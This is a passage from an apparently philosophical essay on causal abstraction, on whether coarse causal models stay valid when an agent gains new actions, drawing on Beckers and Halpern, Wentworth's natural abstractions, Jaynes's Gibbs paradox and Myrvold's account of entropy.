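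Cohen does not commit to indexing. He also considers virtual actions, for which the agent has no policy, such as removing the moon to find out what would happen to the tides. He writes that it is "currently not clear" which of these to admit, though one might restrict them to the physically possible ones. An agent has a practical reason to admit some. Before fitting a longer arm, the robot has to work out what it would do with it, and it can't do that with a model that is valid only for the short arm. If the robot can fit the arm itself, an indexer can reply that its repertoire already included sequences that use the longer arm. That reply is much less convincing if the robot has to ask someone else, who decides whether to give it the arm.

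A proposal by Janzing and Mejia, which Jørgensen and colleagues discuss, makes validity depend even more on the agent's actions. A causal graph shows which variables directly affect which others. Under the proposal, a graph is valid relative to a set of actions if each action changes the way one and only one variable depends on its direct causes, and every variable can be changed in this way by at least one action. A graph can therefore become invalid when the agent loses an action as well as when it gains one. Jørgensen and colleagues think the second requirement may be too restrictive. A doctor who can change only the treatment may predict its effects very well with a graph that also contains the patient's recovery and some factor that influences both, even though she can act directly on neither.

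### Which action counts as which intervention

The indexed definition requires a list of interventions, but agents have actions, and translating actions into interventions is harder than it looks. Suppose the campaign pays the third voter to vote in favour. This may not amount to do(X3 = 1), where X3 is her vote, because she might take the money and vote against. She might also mention the payment to a neighbour, who is disgusted and changes his own vote. If we treat the payment as do(X3 = 1) and the model's prediction then fails, a defender of the model can say that the campaign also intervened on the neighbour. Sofia gave Omar the same excuse when his experiment didn't fit her model.

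Jørgensen and colleagues' impossibility result shows how four plausible conditions lead to that excuse:

- If an action has exactly the results that the model predicts for some intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action never counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on what else is on the list of interventions.
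- An action that creates dependencies which the model's graph rules out doesn't count as an intervention at all.

To prove this, suppose an action that changes something counts as intervention d. By the last condition, its results fit the graph, so some intervention b must reproduce them exactly, though b may alter many variables. If b is added to the list, the action counts as b because the results match, and it still counts as d because a longer list makes no difference. An action can't count as two interventions with different predictions, so d must predict the same results as b, which are the results that occurred. An action therefore counts only as interventions whose predictions came true.

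This is a serious problem for indexing, because no verdict would then change, however many actions the agent gained. Jørgensen and colleagues find that a larger set of actions can turn a valid model into an invalid one, but only under rules that avoid the circularity. We can get such rules by dropping or weakening at least one of the four conditions, but they conflict with one another.

We can adapt one of their examples to see how much validity depends on what the agent can do. A player can stand at one of six positions, numbered 1 to 3 on the left and 4 to 6 on the right. She wins at the odd positions and loses at the even ones. At first she can only choose a side, and she ends up at a random position on it. A coarse model that keeps only the side and the result is valid here, and it predicts a win with probability 2/3 on the left and 1/3 on the right. Then she learns to choose her exact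 position. Positions 2 and 5 are two steps away, and the others are three. Whether the model is still valid depends on which of her actions count as "going left".

| What counts as going left | An action that counts | Chance of a win | Does the model survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any action that ends on the left | Always stand at 1 | 1 | No |
| Only the least specific such action | Choose 1, 2 or 3 at random | 2/3 | Yes |
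| Only the shortest such walk | Always stand at 2 | 0 | No |
| Only actions whose results match the prediction | Choose 1, 2 or 3 at random | 2/3 | Yes, automatically |

The player, the game and the new ability are the same in every row of the table. Jørgensen and colleagues' second and third rules count only the simplest way of carrying out an intervention, but they define simplicity differently. The restriction is sensible. Suppose we want to know how a week of smoking affects the heart, and the participants in our study take up strenuous exercise to compensate. We should not count what they did as an intervention on smoking, because smoking without the exercise would have been simpler. But the measure of simplicity has to come from outside the causal model, or the circularity returns, and the table shows that two reasonable measures can give opposite answers.

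The choice of rule can even change which model a new action makes invalid. Take a fine model in which X3 equals X1 + X2 plus noise, and a coarse one that keeps only X3 and the sum X1 + X2. The fine model is valid for an agent that can set X1 or X2 but not both at once. Suppose the agent learns to set both at once. If an action counts as every intervention whose targets it sets correctly, setting both also counts as setting X1 alone. The fine model then makes a wrong prediction, because in that model X2 stays random when only X1 is set. The coarse model remains valid, because Jørgensen and colleagues allow an intervention to give a variable a new distribution as well as a fixed value. This looks more like a defect of the rule than a fact about abstraction, and a rule that counts only the simplest action would avoid it if setting one variable is simpler than setting two. But someone who used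 the broad rule would conclude that the new ability favoured the coarse model.

So the indexed relation needs a fifth term, the rule that translates actions into interventions. An opponent of indexing could say that this ruins the view, since validity now depends on a convention as well as on what the agent can do. In established sciences the convention is often good enough, because researchers share protocols for proper experiments. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that common sense is enough elsewhere. For example, developers could use several training procedures to try to make a language model more honest, and we have no shared intuition about whether these are all the same intervention.

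An indexer's best reply is to identify actions by what the agent does, without mentioning the results. A campaign can record which advertisements it aired and whom it paid, and these records don't depend on how anyone voted. Cohen's definition similarly gives the same label to the policy the robot runs in the world and the corresponding transformation in its model, so the modeller has to state beforehand what running that policy will do to the model's state. If Omar ran the policy he said he would run, Sofia can't object that he did something else. She has to accept that her model was wrong about that policy.

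Cohen does not reintroduce the circularity when he calls an action surgical on the basis of its effects on the mechanisms, because he uses that label to describe actions, not to test the model. The test is whether the two routes agree, and they can disagree whether or not the action was surgical.

I think this reply succeeds for actions that the agent has already listed, but it gives up part of what made causal models useful. An intervention such as do(X3 = 1) was supposed to cover every way of changing one person's vote, including ways that nobody had tried. A model whose predictions are attached to particular policies has no prediction for a policy that isn't on the list. Jørgensen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about causal models in general. They argue that without an explicit link between actions and interventions, it is unclear how a model could predict the effect of an action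 unless somebody has already observed the system under that action. A campaign that has never paid a voter has to decide what sort of change a payment is before it makes one, and it can't learn this from its records of past advertising.

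## The view that the abstraction itself should fix the interventions

With indexing, someone has to choose both the list of interventions and the rule that translates them into coarse terms. Beckers and Halpern think that leaving these choices free allows models that nobody should call abstractions. They want the abstraction map, tau, to determine both instead. If tau already determines which temperature each arrangement of molecules has, it should also determine what counts as changing the temperature. An agent that gained a new action would then be unable to choose how to classify it.

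### What free choice lets through

In the clearest case, two unrelated models count as transformations of each other because the only allowed intervention is to do nothing. Beckers and Halpern attribute the problem partly to probability. Rubenstein and colleagues' definition compares distributions, so a coarse model can contain any equations for circumstances that never arise.

Their first repair is to require agreement for every distribution over the fine model's outside influences. They prove that this holds exactly when, for each setting of the fine outside influences, a single setting of the coarse ones makes the two routes lead to the same state for every allowed intervention. The unrelated models fail this test.

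A free choice of omega can still hide a causal difference between models. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two binary variables, which we can picture as lamps. In model A, the first lamp is on or off at random and the second copies it. In model B, each lamp is on or off at random, independently. The modeller allows setting the first lamp in A, and in B allows only setting both lamps to the same value. Tau leaves every state as it is, and omega pairs do(X1 = 0) in A with do(X1 = 0, X2 = 0) in B. Both interventions leave both lamps off, so each model counts as a transformation of the other, even though the lamps are connected only in A.

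Beckers and Halpern concede that nothing is wrong if we look only at these interventions. They object that the two maps, tau and omega, are inconsistent. If tau leaves every state unchanged, omega should leave every intervention unchanged too, so it should map do(X1 = 0) to itself.

The mismatch matters when an agent gains an action. Suppose a woman owns the lamps of model B but plans with model A, so she believes that the first lamp controls the second. While she can only set them together, she sees nothing that contradicts this belief. Once she can switch off the first lamp alone, she can do so and see that the second does not change, contrary to her belief.

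### How tau determines omega

The rule for deriving omega is the same one under which doubling an object's mass translates to doing nothing. A fine intervention's translation depends only on which coarse states the intervention leaves possible, including states that come from combinations of values the equations rule out. Each fine intervention has at most one translation.

The result depends heavily on the choice of summary. Let S be 1 if at least one bulb is shining, as before, and let N be the number of bulbs shining.

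| Fine intervention | Possible S | Translation with S | Possible N | Translation with N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0, 1 | Do nothing | 0, 1, 2 | Do nothing |
| do(B1 = 0) | 0, 1 | Do nothing | 0, 1 | None |
| do(B1 = 1) | 1 | do(S = 1) | 1, 2 | None |
| do(B1 = 0, B2 = 0) | 0 | do(S = 0) | 0 | do(N = 0) |
| do(B1 = 1, B2 = 0) | 1 | do(S = 1) | 1 | do(N = 1) |

Unscrewing the first bulb leaves both values of S possible, so it counts as doing nothing when S is the coarse variable. When N is the coarse variable, unscrewing the bulb has no translation, because no coarse intervention leaves exactly the values 0 and 1 possible.

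Beckers and Halpern build their stricter relations on this rule. A coarse model is a tau-abstraction of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

- Tau reaches every coarse state, so the coarse model can't contain possibilities that correspond to nothing in the fine one.
- The two models agree case by case, as in the first repair, and every setting of the coarse outside influences corresponds to some setting of the fine ones.
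- The coarse list of interventions consists of exactly the translations of the fine list.

The separate requirement that omega preserve order is no longer needed, because they prove that the derived omega always does so.

The modeller still supplies the list of allowed interventions on the fine-grained model. If the lists for both lamp models contain only joint settings of the lamps, model A is still a tau-abstraction of model B. The abstraction now determines how interventions translate, but the woman who learns to switch off one lamp is surprised in the same way as before.

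Strong abstraction closes this gap by putting every intervention that has a translation on the fine list and requiring the coarse list to contain every possible intervention on the coarse variables. Model A is not a strong abstraction of model B, since do(X1 = 0) translates as itself and the two models give different results for the second lamp. S fails too, because removing one bulb translates as doing nothing, yet it lowers the chance that S is 1 from 3/4 to 1/2. N passes because fixing N requires setting both bulbs, and every way of getting a given N has the same effect on the light.

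### Must each coarse variable have its own cluster?

Constructive abstraction is the strictest of Beckers and Halpern's relations. It is a strong abstraction in which the fine variables are grouped into separate clusters and each coarse variable is calculated from its own cluster alone. Some fine variables may belong to no cluster and are ignored. The abstraction to N is constructive, with the two bulbs as N's cluster. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most common kind in practice, and they conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under minor technical conditions.

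John Wentworth doubts the conjecture in his undated review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*. He first offered a fluid as a counterexample, whose moving particles can be described one by one or by their density at each point in space. He withdrew it in the comments, concluding that it was not a tau-abstraction, and proposed another in which the fine model scrambles the order of its variables and the coarse model unscrambles them.

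In a small invented version of the scrambling example, a laboratory tests blood samples from two patients in a machine with two slots, and a technician may swap the tubes. The fine model records the samples, whether the tubes were swapped, and the reading in each slot. The coarse model records the samples and each patient's result. Fixing the order of the tubes translates to doing nothing in the coarse model, which is correct because each patient still gets her own result. Forcing the reading in slot 1 has no translation unless we also fix the order, since the reading could belong to either patient. Every intervention that has a translation gives matching results in the two models, so the abstraction is strong. But it is not constructive with this tau, because both patients' results depend on the order of the tubes, which is a single variable.

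The conjecture might still hold with added technical conditions, and Wentworth does not rule out that a different tau would make his example constructive. For an agent, the example shows that a coarse variable can be well behaved even when no separate part of the system corresponds to it.

### Which new actions a strong abstraction covers

Suppose an agent plans with a strong abstraction and gains a new action. If the derived omega translates the action, then the action was on the list of allowed fine interventions from the start, even though nobody could carry it out, and the coarse model predicts its effects correctly. If omega doesn't translate it, the definition doesn't require the coarse model to predict its effects correctly.

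This rules out two of the three kinds of failure described earlier. Actions with conflicting effects can't surprise the agent, because a summary that groups them together was never a strong abstraction. The lever's law, for instance, fails even while the lever is intact, since setting W1 to 2 and W2 to 0 translates as setting the average to 1. Unregistered changes can't occur either, because an action that counts as doing nothing leaves the coarse variables as they were.

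The standard also doesn't require us to decide what belongs to an agent's repertoire. In the example of the two medicines that are harmless alone, T records whether the person has taken any. Taking one medicine and taking both each translate as do(T = 1), but their effects differ, so T fails the standard whether or not we count sequences of actions as part of the repertoire.

Actions with no coarse counterpart are still a problem. When somebody brings a ladder into the bulb room and removes the first bulb, N becomes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and no intervention on N reproduces that. The same problem arises when a campaign bribes one voter. The agent never wrongly predicts the effect of an action its model can describe, but it may be unable to predict the effect of an action it has just acquired. It could keep its predictions exact by refusing to use such actions, but then it would gain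 nothing from the ladder.

Whether an abstraction is strong can depend on details that seem minor. Beckers and Halpern list the theorem about averages among their constructive abstractions. By their definition, it isn't constructive if there are several causes that can each take any real value, because setting one cause then counts as doing nothing and yet changes the average. If there is a single effect and each cause can only be 0 or 1, the abstraction is constructive, and setting one cause has no translation.

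### Widening the range of interventions

One way to cover more new actions is to allow soft interventions in the coarse model as well as do-interventions, which are also called hard interventions. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* illustrates the gain with a circuit that adds two binary digits. The fine model has one variable for each digit of the answer, and the coarse model has a single variable for the whole sum. If somebody forces the last digit to be 1, a sum of 0 becomes 1, a sum of 1 stays the same, and a sum of 2 becomes 3. No hard intervention on the sum does this, but a soft one does. It replaces the equation

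$$Y_3 = Y_1 + Y_2 \quad \text{with} \quad Y_3 = 2Y_1Y_2 + 1$$

where Y1 and Y2 are the digits being added.

The same approach can give the missing ladder action a counterpart, but the coarse model's outside influences must then include the detail about individual bulbs that N was meant to discard. Suppose the coarse model has one outside influence for the bulbs, equal to E1 + E2. When this sum is 1, either bulb could be the one shining. Removing the first bulb leaves N at 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so no new equation for N is correct in both cases. If the coarse model instead keeps E1 and E2 as separate outside influences, the counterpart is N = E2.

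In their paper on soft interventions, Massidda and colleagues also found that the translation can become ambiguous. In one example, the coarse model records only whether certain whole numbers are even, and the outside influences never make the first two numbers odd together. A soft intervention then makes the third number the sum of the first two. Two coarse rules fit every case that arises. Under one, the third number is even only when the first two are both even. Under the other, it is even when they are both even or both odd. The paper requires the coarse rule to agree with the detailed model in every state, including states that never arise, which selects the second rule. This is a useful precaution for an agent whose abilities may grow, because a new action might make both numbers odd for the first time.

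Massidda and colleagues do not let a soft intervention create new causal connections. This excludes an ordinary kind of new ability, making one thing respond to another. For example, if an occupant of the bulb room fits a sensor that turns on the first bulb when there is no daylight, the bulb starts to depend on daylight, which never affected it before.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) drop that restriction in *Causal Abstraction* and go further by defining an "interventional", which takes a variable's existing equation and returns a new one. For example, it could rewire a bulb so that it is on exactly when it would have been off. Doing this twice restores the original wiring, whereas removing a bulb twice has the same effect as removing it once. Their framework also allows changes that leave a model with no consistent state. If the sensor measures the light in the room, including light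 from its own bulb, then on a dark day with the other bulb off, the sensor's bulb would have to be on exactly when it is off.

With so much freedom, an interventional need not correspond to changing any natural part of the system. Geiger and colleagues therefore pick out families of interventionals that combine in the way hard interventions do: changes to different variables can come in either order, and a second change to the same variable replaces the first. Such a family is equivalent to hard interventions on some other set of variables. For example, making the third digit of a number a 7 is not a hard intervention on the whole number, because it leaves the other digits alone, but it is a hard intervention if each digit is a separate variable.

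We can treat the laboratory example the same way. The intervention "Make the first patient's result negative, whichever slot her tube is in" does not fix the reading in either slot. If we redescribe the two readings as two patients' results, it becomes a hard intervention, and each result gets its own cluster. Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for artificial neural networks, where researchers think a single concept is often spread over many overlapping neurons.

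Some new actions still have no translation. When Geiger and colleagues define constructive abstraction, they derive an omega that covers only hard interventions on whole clusters, so it does not cover removing one bulb out of two.

Lorenz and Tull start from the coarse model. The basic step in their account of constructive abstraction is to map an intervention on a coarse variable to an intervention on every variable in its cluster, with the values left open. They also define a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction, in which each coarse equation corresponds to a definite piece of the fine model. For deterministic models, a constructive abstraction has this property if other clusters influence each cluster only through the clusters of its direct coarse causes. Models with chance in their equations need a somewhat stricter condition. Lorenz and Tull point out that the relation can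 be defined without mentioning interventions, which takes Beckers and Halpern's idea to its limit. They leave open whether all the constructive abstractions that matter in practice are of this kind.

An invented example shows why the stronger relation might help an agent with new abilities. A dial moves x pounds from one bank account to another, and each account starts with 50 pounds. The coarse model keeps only the dial and the total. The total is 100 at every dial setting, so the coarse model has no connection between them, and the abstraction is constructive. If the agent then learns to hold the receiving account at 50 while the money still leaves the other one, the total becomes 100 − x, which depends on the dial.

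A mechanism-level abstraction excludes this case, because the dial influences both accounts even though the coarse model shows no connection. More generally, if no hidden influences enter a cluster, fixing part of the cluster cannot expose one. The new action may still lack a coarse counterpart, but it won't make the coarse variable depend on clusters that had no direct connection to it before.

### Earthquakes and actions that nobody can take

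Philosophers of causation similarly disagree about whether causal claims depend on what agents can do. In *Causation as a Secondary Quality*, Peter Menzies and Huw Price (1993) hold that one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. In their view, being a cause depends on how things can serve as means for agents, much as being red depends on how things look to normal observers.

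An obvious objection is that earthquakes have causes, although nobody can move continental plates. Menzies and Price reply that we extend the notion of cause by similarity. Intrinsic features of a situation allow people to bring about one event by means of another. If a situation beyond our control has the same features, we can speak of causes there too. We can compare an earthquake, for example, with a seismologist's working model of a fault.

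James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), finds this reply unsatisfactory. A small model resembles a real fault in some respects and differs in others, and deciding which respects matter already requires causal knowledge. He defines interventions without mentioning agents, so a natural event can qualify. An intervention on X with respect to Y changes X in a way that overrides X's usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of Y's other causes. The intervention need only be possible in principle, so friction between plates causes earthquakes if an intervention on the friction would change the earthquakes, even if nobody could ever carry it out.

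Menzies and Price's view supports indexing only in part. They write about what a free agent could do, not what a particular agent can do today, so causes don't differ between a woman without a ladder and her neighbour who has one. Applied to abstractions, their view would let an agent extend a coarse law to a new action when the new situation is similar enough to those it has already controlled. In difficult cases, it is hard to see how the agent could judge that similarity. Someone who has only ever moved the lever can't tell from experience whether setting the two causes separately is similar in the respects that matter.

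On Woodward's view, what an agent can do has no bearing on whether its causal claims are true. Taking the lever apart would show that the claim "raising the average to 1 gives this value of Z" had never been well defined, because there were always several ways to raise the average, with different results. It would not make the law about the average false. Strong abstraction fits this view well because it tests every way of setting a coarse variable, including ways that nobody has available. The practical drawback is that an agent may be unable to find out whether its abstractions meet this standard until it has gained the ability that would break them, as with the lever's two averages.

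### Useful models that fail

The stricter standard also rules out models that people have good reasons to use. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, an image is a grid of 100 by 100 black or white pixels. The coarse model keeps the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half, which is enough if some visual effect depends only on those two counts.

This model is not a strong abstraction because we cannot set one count without restricting the other. To fix the upper count, we have to set every pixel in the upper half. Half of those pixels are also in the left half, so the left count can then take only 2,501 of its 5,001 values. But the model is a tau-abstraction if we allow only interventions that set all 7,500 pixels in the upper and left halves. A single count of the black pixels among those 7,500 would be a strong abstraction, but it would lose the information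 that the visual effect depends on.

Temperature raises a similar problem. Suppose tau calculates the temperature of the gas in a tank from the average energy of its molecules. One fine-grained intervention sends every molecule in the same direction, parallel to the lid. It has a translation because it fixes the temperature, but the molecules put no pressure on the lid until collisions scatter them. A model that predicts pressure from temperature is therefore not a strong abstraction. But this failure depends on an arrangement of 10^22 molecules that no one will ever produce, so it isn't a good reason for an engineer to give up the model.

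Beckers and Halpern recognise the problem and say that the weaker relations suit some applications better. For models such as the one with kinetic and potential energy, they recommend shortening the fine list until the abstraction holds. This works, but tau can't determine which interventions to remove. We leave the parallel molecules off the list because nobody can arrange them. So the most natural way to make the strict standard usable is to ask again what agents can do, and the answer may change when they gain new abilities.

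## The view that good abstractions survive new abilities

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works on the theory of agents, thinks luck has little to do with which abstractions survive a new ability. It looks like luck if we have to keep shortening the list of interventions until an abstraction holds, but in his view, the way physical systems carry information favours some summaries over others, so agents with very different abilities should arrive at the same ones. An agent's best abstractions should then remain useful when it gains new actions.

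### Information that matters far away

Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis, and he explains it to Daniel Filan in episode 15 of the AXRP podcast. The hypothesis has three parts. Many kinds of agents will converge on roughly the same abstractions of the physical world. Humans mostly use those abstractions already. The abstractions come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, because very little of the information about any small region reaches regions far away.

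The third part is based on a mathematical result called the telephone theorem. In the children's game of telephone, each player whispers a message to the next. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player passes on the opposite of what they heard a tenth of the time. The message is right about 55 percent of the time after ten whispers and about 51 percent after twenty, barely better than guessing.

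The theorem applies to worlds like ours, where things directly affect only their neighbours. We can surround a region with nested layers, chosen so that the inside of each layer affects the outside only through the layer itself. No layer can carry more information about the region than the layer before it. The amount can't rise and can't fall below zero, so it eventually levels off, and from then on each layer passes on almost everything it receives. Any information about the region that still matters far away must therefore be almost perfectly conserved from layer to layer, because noise wipes out the rest.

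In a sealed, insulated tank of gas, the total energy and the number of molecules stay constant, but knowing one molecule's position soon becomes useless. Wentworth illustrates this with billiard balls, estimating that each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's path. At that rate, an error of a nanometre would grow to about a metre in thirty collisions.

He applies the same idea to agents, which he treats as things that influence distant parts of the world. They can do so only through effects that persist over that distance, so any agent with distant goals should care about the same few quantities. This suggests that many new actions would do little damage to existing abstractions. Someone who learns to push a single molecule in the tank will change the later path of nearly every other molecule, but a thermometer in the tank wall will respond only to the energy she added.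 Once the gas has settled, her action is equivalent at the coarse level to adding a little heat.

Filan asks how information can get lost if physics is deterministic and different starting states always lead to different later states. Wentworth replies that the loss occurs between the system and the observer. Many states of a billiard table look the same to someone measuring with a ruler, and the differences they miss soon determine where the balls go. He adds that no observer could avoid this completely, because the atoms in one person cannot encode the states of all the atoms elsewhere.

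This reply makes the loss depend partly on the observer's instruments, and better instruments can recover some of what seemed to be gone. *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023) mentions the spin echo experiment of 1950. Magnetic nuclei in a sample start in step and drift apart until their combined signal fades, as if noise had destroyed it. A well-timed pulse then reverses the drift, and the signal comes back. "The signal has gone" is a good summary of the sample for a physicist who can't apply the pulse, but it leaves out something useful to one who can.

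Wentworth says that his mathematics doesn't yet address which agents should converge on the same abstractions. As evidence that people do, he notes that babies learn a word such as "apple" from one or two examples. By his rough count, learning it by brute force would take about two to the power of a million examples, so babies must already have some idea of which concepts are likely to have names. But babies all have similar senses and bodies, so this is weak evidence about agents whose abilities differ.

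People once classed whales as fish, and Filan suggests that this was a mistake about the natural categories. Wentworth disagrees, because whales share many properties with fish, and the fish category is still more useful for thinking about their body shape. Once biologists could read genetic code, however, classifying animals by descent became more useful for most other purposes. On this account, the new ability didn't invalidate the old category, but it changed which category biologists had most reason to use.

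*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives a more cautious view. It compares shared abstractions to the similar shapes of sharks and dolphins, which evolved under similar pressures from very different ancestors. Such convergence can be real and useful but still "contingent and fragile" when the pressures change, and a new set of actions might well change them.

### Two conditions on a summary

*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives the idea a more precise form. A latent is a variable that we don't observe directly but use to explain what we do observe. Suppose a system has parts X1 to Xn, and let Λ be a summary of them. In a simple exact form, the two conditions for Λ to be a natural latent are

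$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda), \qquad P(\Lambda \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) = P(\Lambda \mid X_i) \text{ for every } i$$

The first condition, mediation, requires the parts to be independent once we know the summary. The second, redundancy, requires that we can learn as much about the summary from any single part as from all the parts together. The standard example is a gas at equilibrium, divided into large chunks. Every chunk has the same temperature, so we can measure it in any of them. Once we know the temperature, learning the exact state of one chunk gives us no more information about another.

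The paper's main claim is that natural latents guarantee translation between agents and that, without further assumptions, no other latents do. Suppose one agent's summary A makes X1 and X2 independent, and another agent can work out her summary B from either X1 or X2 alone. If these conditions hold exactly, A determines B. This is because, once A is fixed, B is a function of X1 and also of X2, which are independent, so B is independent of itself and must be constant. If both summaries satisfy both conditions, each determines the other, and the agents can translate in either direction.

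The argument also applies to agents of unequal ability. An agent with a much more detailed summary can still work out the simpler description, B, as long as her summary makes the parts independent and both agents assign the same probabilities to the same parts.

The two conditions also suggest that a summary will survive new actions. If an agent learns to disturb one chunk of the gas, it can still read the original temperature from the others. Learning further detail about one chunk doesn't help it predict the rest.

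But both conditions are about probabilities in the undisturbed system, not interventions. While the lever that controls two causes at once is intact, W1 and W2 are always equal, so their common level is a perfect natural latent. We can read it from either cause, and once we know it, neither cause gives us any more information about the other. Yet the coarse law for Z fails once somebody takes the lever apart, and we can't predict that from the two conditions.

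Temperature owes its robustness to heat flow as well as to the two conditions. If somebody heats one chunk of gas, the chunks differ in temperature until heat flows between them and they agree again. No similar process brings W1 and W2 back into agreement once the lever is in pieces. A summary is therefore a much safer choice when a physical process keeps restoring the agreement it relies on than when that agreement holds because nobody has yet been able to break it.

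### Summaries that change with capacity

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), a post on the Alignment Forum, asks when agents with different goals would choose the same summary. An agent observes its situation, writes down one of a limited number of symbols, and later acts on that symbol alone. The summary is the rule that assigns a symbol to each situation.

If we assume nothing about the world, agents with different goals have hardly any preferences in common. David Blackwell proved that one summary serves every possible goal at least as well as another only if we can produce the second from the first, perhaps by discarding information or adding noise. So if two summaries have the same number of symbols but divide the situations differently, each is better than the other for some goal. Any stronger agreement has to come from regularities in the world.

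The post then constructs a world with such regularities, in which all agents agree but what they agree on depends on their capacity. We can picture it as a card game. Each card has one of four colours and one of five shapes, and all twenty combinations are equally likely. The agent sees a card and writes down a symbol. Later, knowing only the symbol, it guesses either the card's colour or its shape and names an outcome it would like. If the guess is right, the outcome happens, except that a correct colour guess fails 1 percent of the time. If the guess is wrong, nothing happens. The agent cares only about the outcome and uses its symbols as well as possible.

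With four symbols, the agent should record the colour, which gets it the outcome it wants 99 percent of the time. Recording the shape would succeed only 80 percent of the time, because two shapes would have to share a symbol. With five symbols, the agent should record the shape, which always gets it the outcome it wants. Recording the colour would still succeed 99 percent of the time, or 99.2 percent if the agent used the spare symbol to mark one shape. These choices are best whichever outcome the agent wants. Since knowing the shape doesn't help to predict the colour, an agent that gains a fifth symbol should drop its old summary completely.

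In this game, only the agent's memory changes, but we can adapt the game so that the agent gains new actions. Suppose an agent with five symbols can at first guess only colours, and then learns to guess shapes. Its best summary again changes from colour to shape.

An agent that kept recording colour instead of switching would lose only one percentage point here, but it would lose more if the colour guesses were less reliable. If they failed 15 percent of the time, colour would still be the best choice with four symbols, at 85 percent against 80, but an agent with five symbols would gain 15 points by learning to guess shapes.

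A second example in *Natural Abstraction* fits Wentworth's view better. With four symbols, one summary is again best for every goal. This is also true with fourteen symbols, but not with five to thirteen. Even so, every optimal summary with more than four symbols is a refinement of the one with four, so a more capable agent splits the old categories without abandoning them. The extra symbols also add little to what an agent can achieve.

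The post suggests that natural abstractions would need to behave this way to be useful in practice. It also concedes that its example shows convergence only in a world designed to produce it. To claim that agents of different capacity will share abstractions, we would need realistic conditions that rule out worlds like the first one. The post guesses that it is not too hard to find conditions that make such changes unusual, but it isn't clear that realistic conditions would rule them out altogether.

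### Two kinds of argon

Gases are a fairer test than invented games, because temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In *The Gibbs Paradox* (1992), the physicist E. T. Jaynes imagines that argon comes in two kinds, though nobody knows this. They are identical except that only the second dissolves in Whifnium, a substance nobody has discovered yet.

The case turns on entropy, which limits how much work we can get out of a system. Suppose a tank has two equal halves with a partition between them and one mole of gas in each, at the same temperature and pressure. If we remove the partition, the gases mix. When the gases are of different kinds, the entropy rises by

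$$\Delta S = -nR\left[f \ln f + (1-f)\ln(1-f)\right]$$

where n is the total number of moles, R is the gas constant and f is the fraction of the first kind. With n = 2 and f = 1/2 this is 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. When the gases are of the same kind, the entropy doesn't change at all.

Before the discovery of Whifnium, physicists treat all argon as one gas and say that mixing two samples changes nothing. This accounts correctly for every measurement they can make. After the discovery, they can prepare pure samples of each kind of argon, and they say that mixing these raises the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin, even though every atom may follow the same path as before.

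The difference matters in practice. If we put a piston made of Whifnium beside the partition and then remove the partition, the second kind of argon passes through the piston but the first kind can't. The first kind therefore pushes the piston as it expands to fill the tank. At 300 kelvin this yields RT ln 2, or about 1.7 kilojoules of work. A second piston, made of a material that lets only the first kind through, yields the same amount. The total is about 3.5 kilojoules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres.

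In causal abstraction terms, the old coarse model keeps the temperature, pressure, volume and amount of argon. The separated gases and the mixed gas have the same coarse state, yet the pistons get 3.5 kilojoules from the separated gases and nothing from the mixed gas. Total cholesterol failed in the same way, because two ways of reaching the same total had opposite effects on the heart.

Jaynes points out that the old description remains useful to anyone who doesn't use the new pistons. They can go on ascribing zero entropy to the mixing of argon and still predict every measurement that the old methods allow. This fits the general result that an abstraction valid for a set of interventions is also valid for every subset of that set.

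But everyone who handles the gas has to keep to the old methods. If somebody secretly uses the special pistons, an observer who has never heard of them sees 3.5 kilojoules of heat leave the surroundings and turn entirely into work while the argon appears unchanged, which looks like a violation of the second law. The person with the pistons sees no violation, because the entropy of the argon rose by as much as the entropy of the surroundings fell. She could be fooled in the same way if the second kind of argon is really two kinds and someone else can separate them. Jaynes thinks this could go on forever, since a physical system always has more large-scale variables than we control or observe.

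Jaynes calls his story only slightly fanciful, because the discovery of isotopes was nearly such a case. *Indistinguishability* (2016) notes that chemists treat most substances as uniform even though they are mixtures of isotopes. It reports Nico van Kampen's argument that a chemist who ignores the entropy of mixing makes no practical error as long as he can't get work out of the difference between the isotopes. McGlynn (2025) judges Jaynes's treatment logically consistent.

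### Entropy relative to available means

The philosopher Wayne Myrvold turns this way of thinking into a general definition. In *The Science of ΘΔ^cs* (2020), whose title is an old abbreviation for "thermo-dynamics", he treats thermodynamics as a theory of what manipulations do to physical systems. Such a theory specifies a system, some variables that count as manipulable, and a set of possible manipulations, which he calls ℳ. The entropy difference between states a and b is then

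$$S_{\mathcal{M}}(a \to b) = \sup_{M \in \mathcal{M}(a \to b)} \sum_i \frac{Q_i}{T_i}$$

where Q_i is the heat that the system takes from a reservoir at temperature T_i. In words, we consider every available way of getting from a to b, add up the heat taken in each time, divided by the temperature of its source, and take the highest total that the available ways reach or approach.

We can apply the definition to the argon, with a as the separated state and b as the mixed one. If we have only the partition, ordinary pistons and heat baths, the best we can do is remove the partition. The gas then takes in no heat, so the entropy difference is 0. With the special pistons, the gas can take in 3.5 kilojoules at 300 kelvin while doing the same amount of work, so the difference is 11.5 joules per kelvin. The calculation doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs. Allowing more manipulations can raise the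 highest total but can't lower it.

This resembles the indexed view, on which an abstraction's validity depends on what the agent can do, but Myrvold makes entropy relative to a stated set of manipulations, which may include some that no human can carry out. Climate researchers, for example, treat volcanic emissions as an input they can vary, although nobody controls volcanoes. Myrvold denies that this makes entropy subjective, because physics determines how the system responds once we have chosen the set.

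However, *Explanation of the Gibbs paradox within the framework of quantum thermodynamics* finds that less precise control can make the work associated with mixing larger or smaller, depending on the situation, so more control doesn't always increase that work.

### What unequal agents can share

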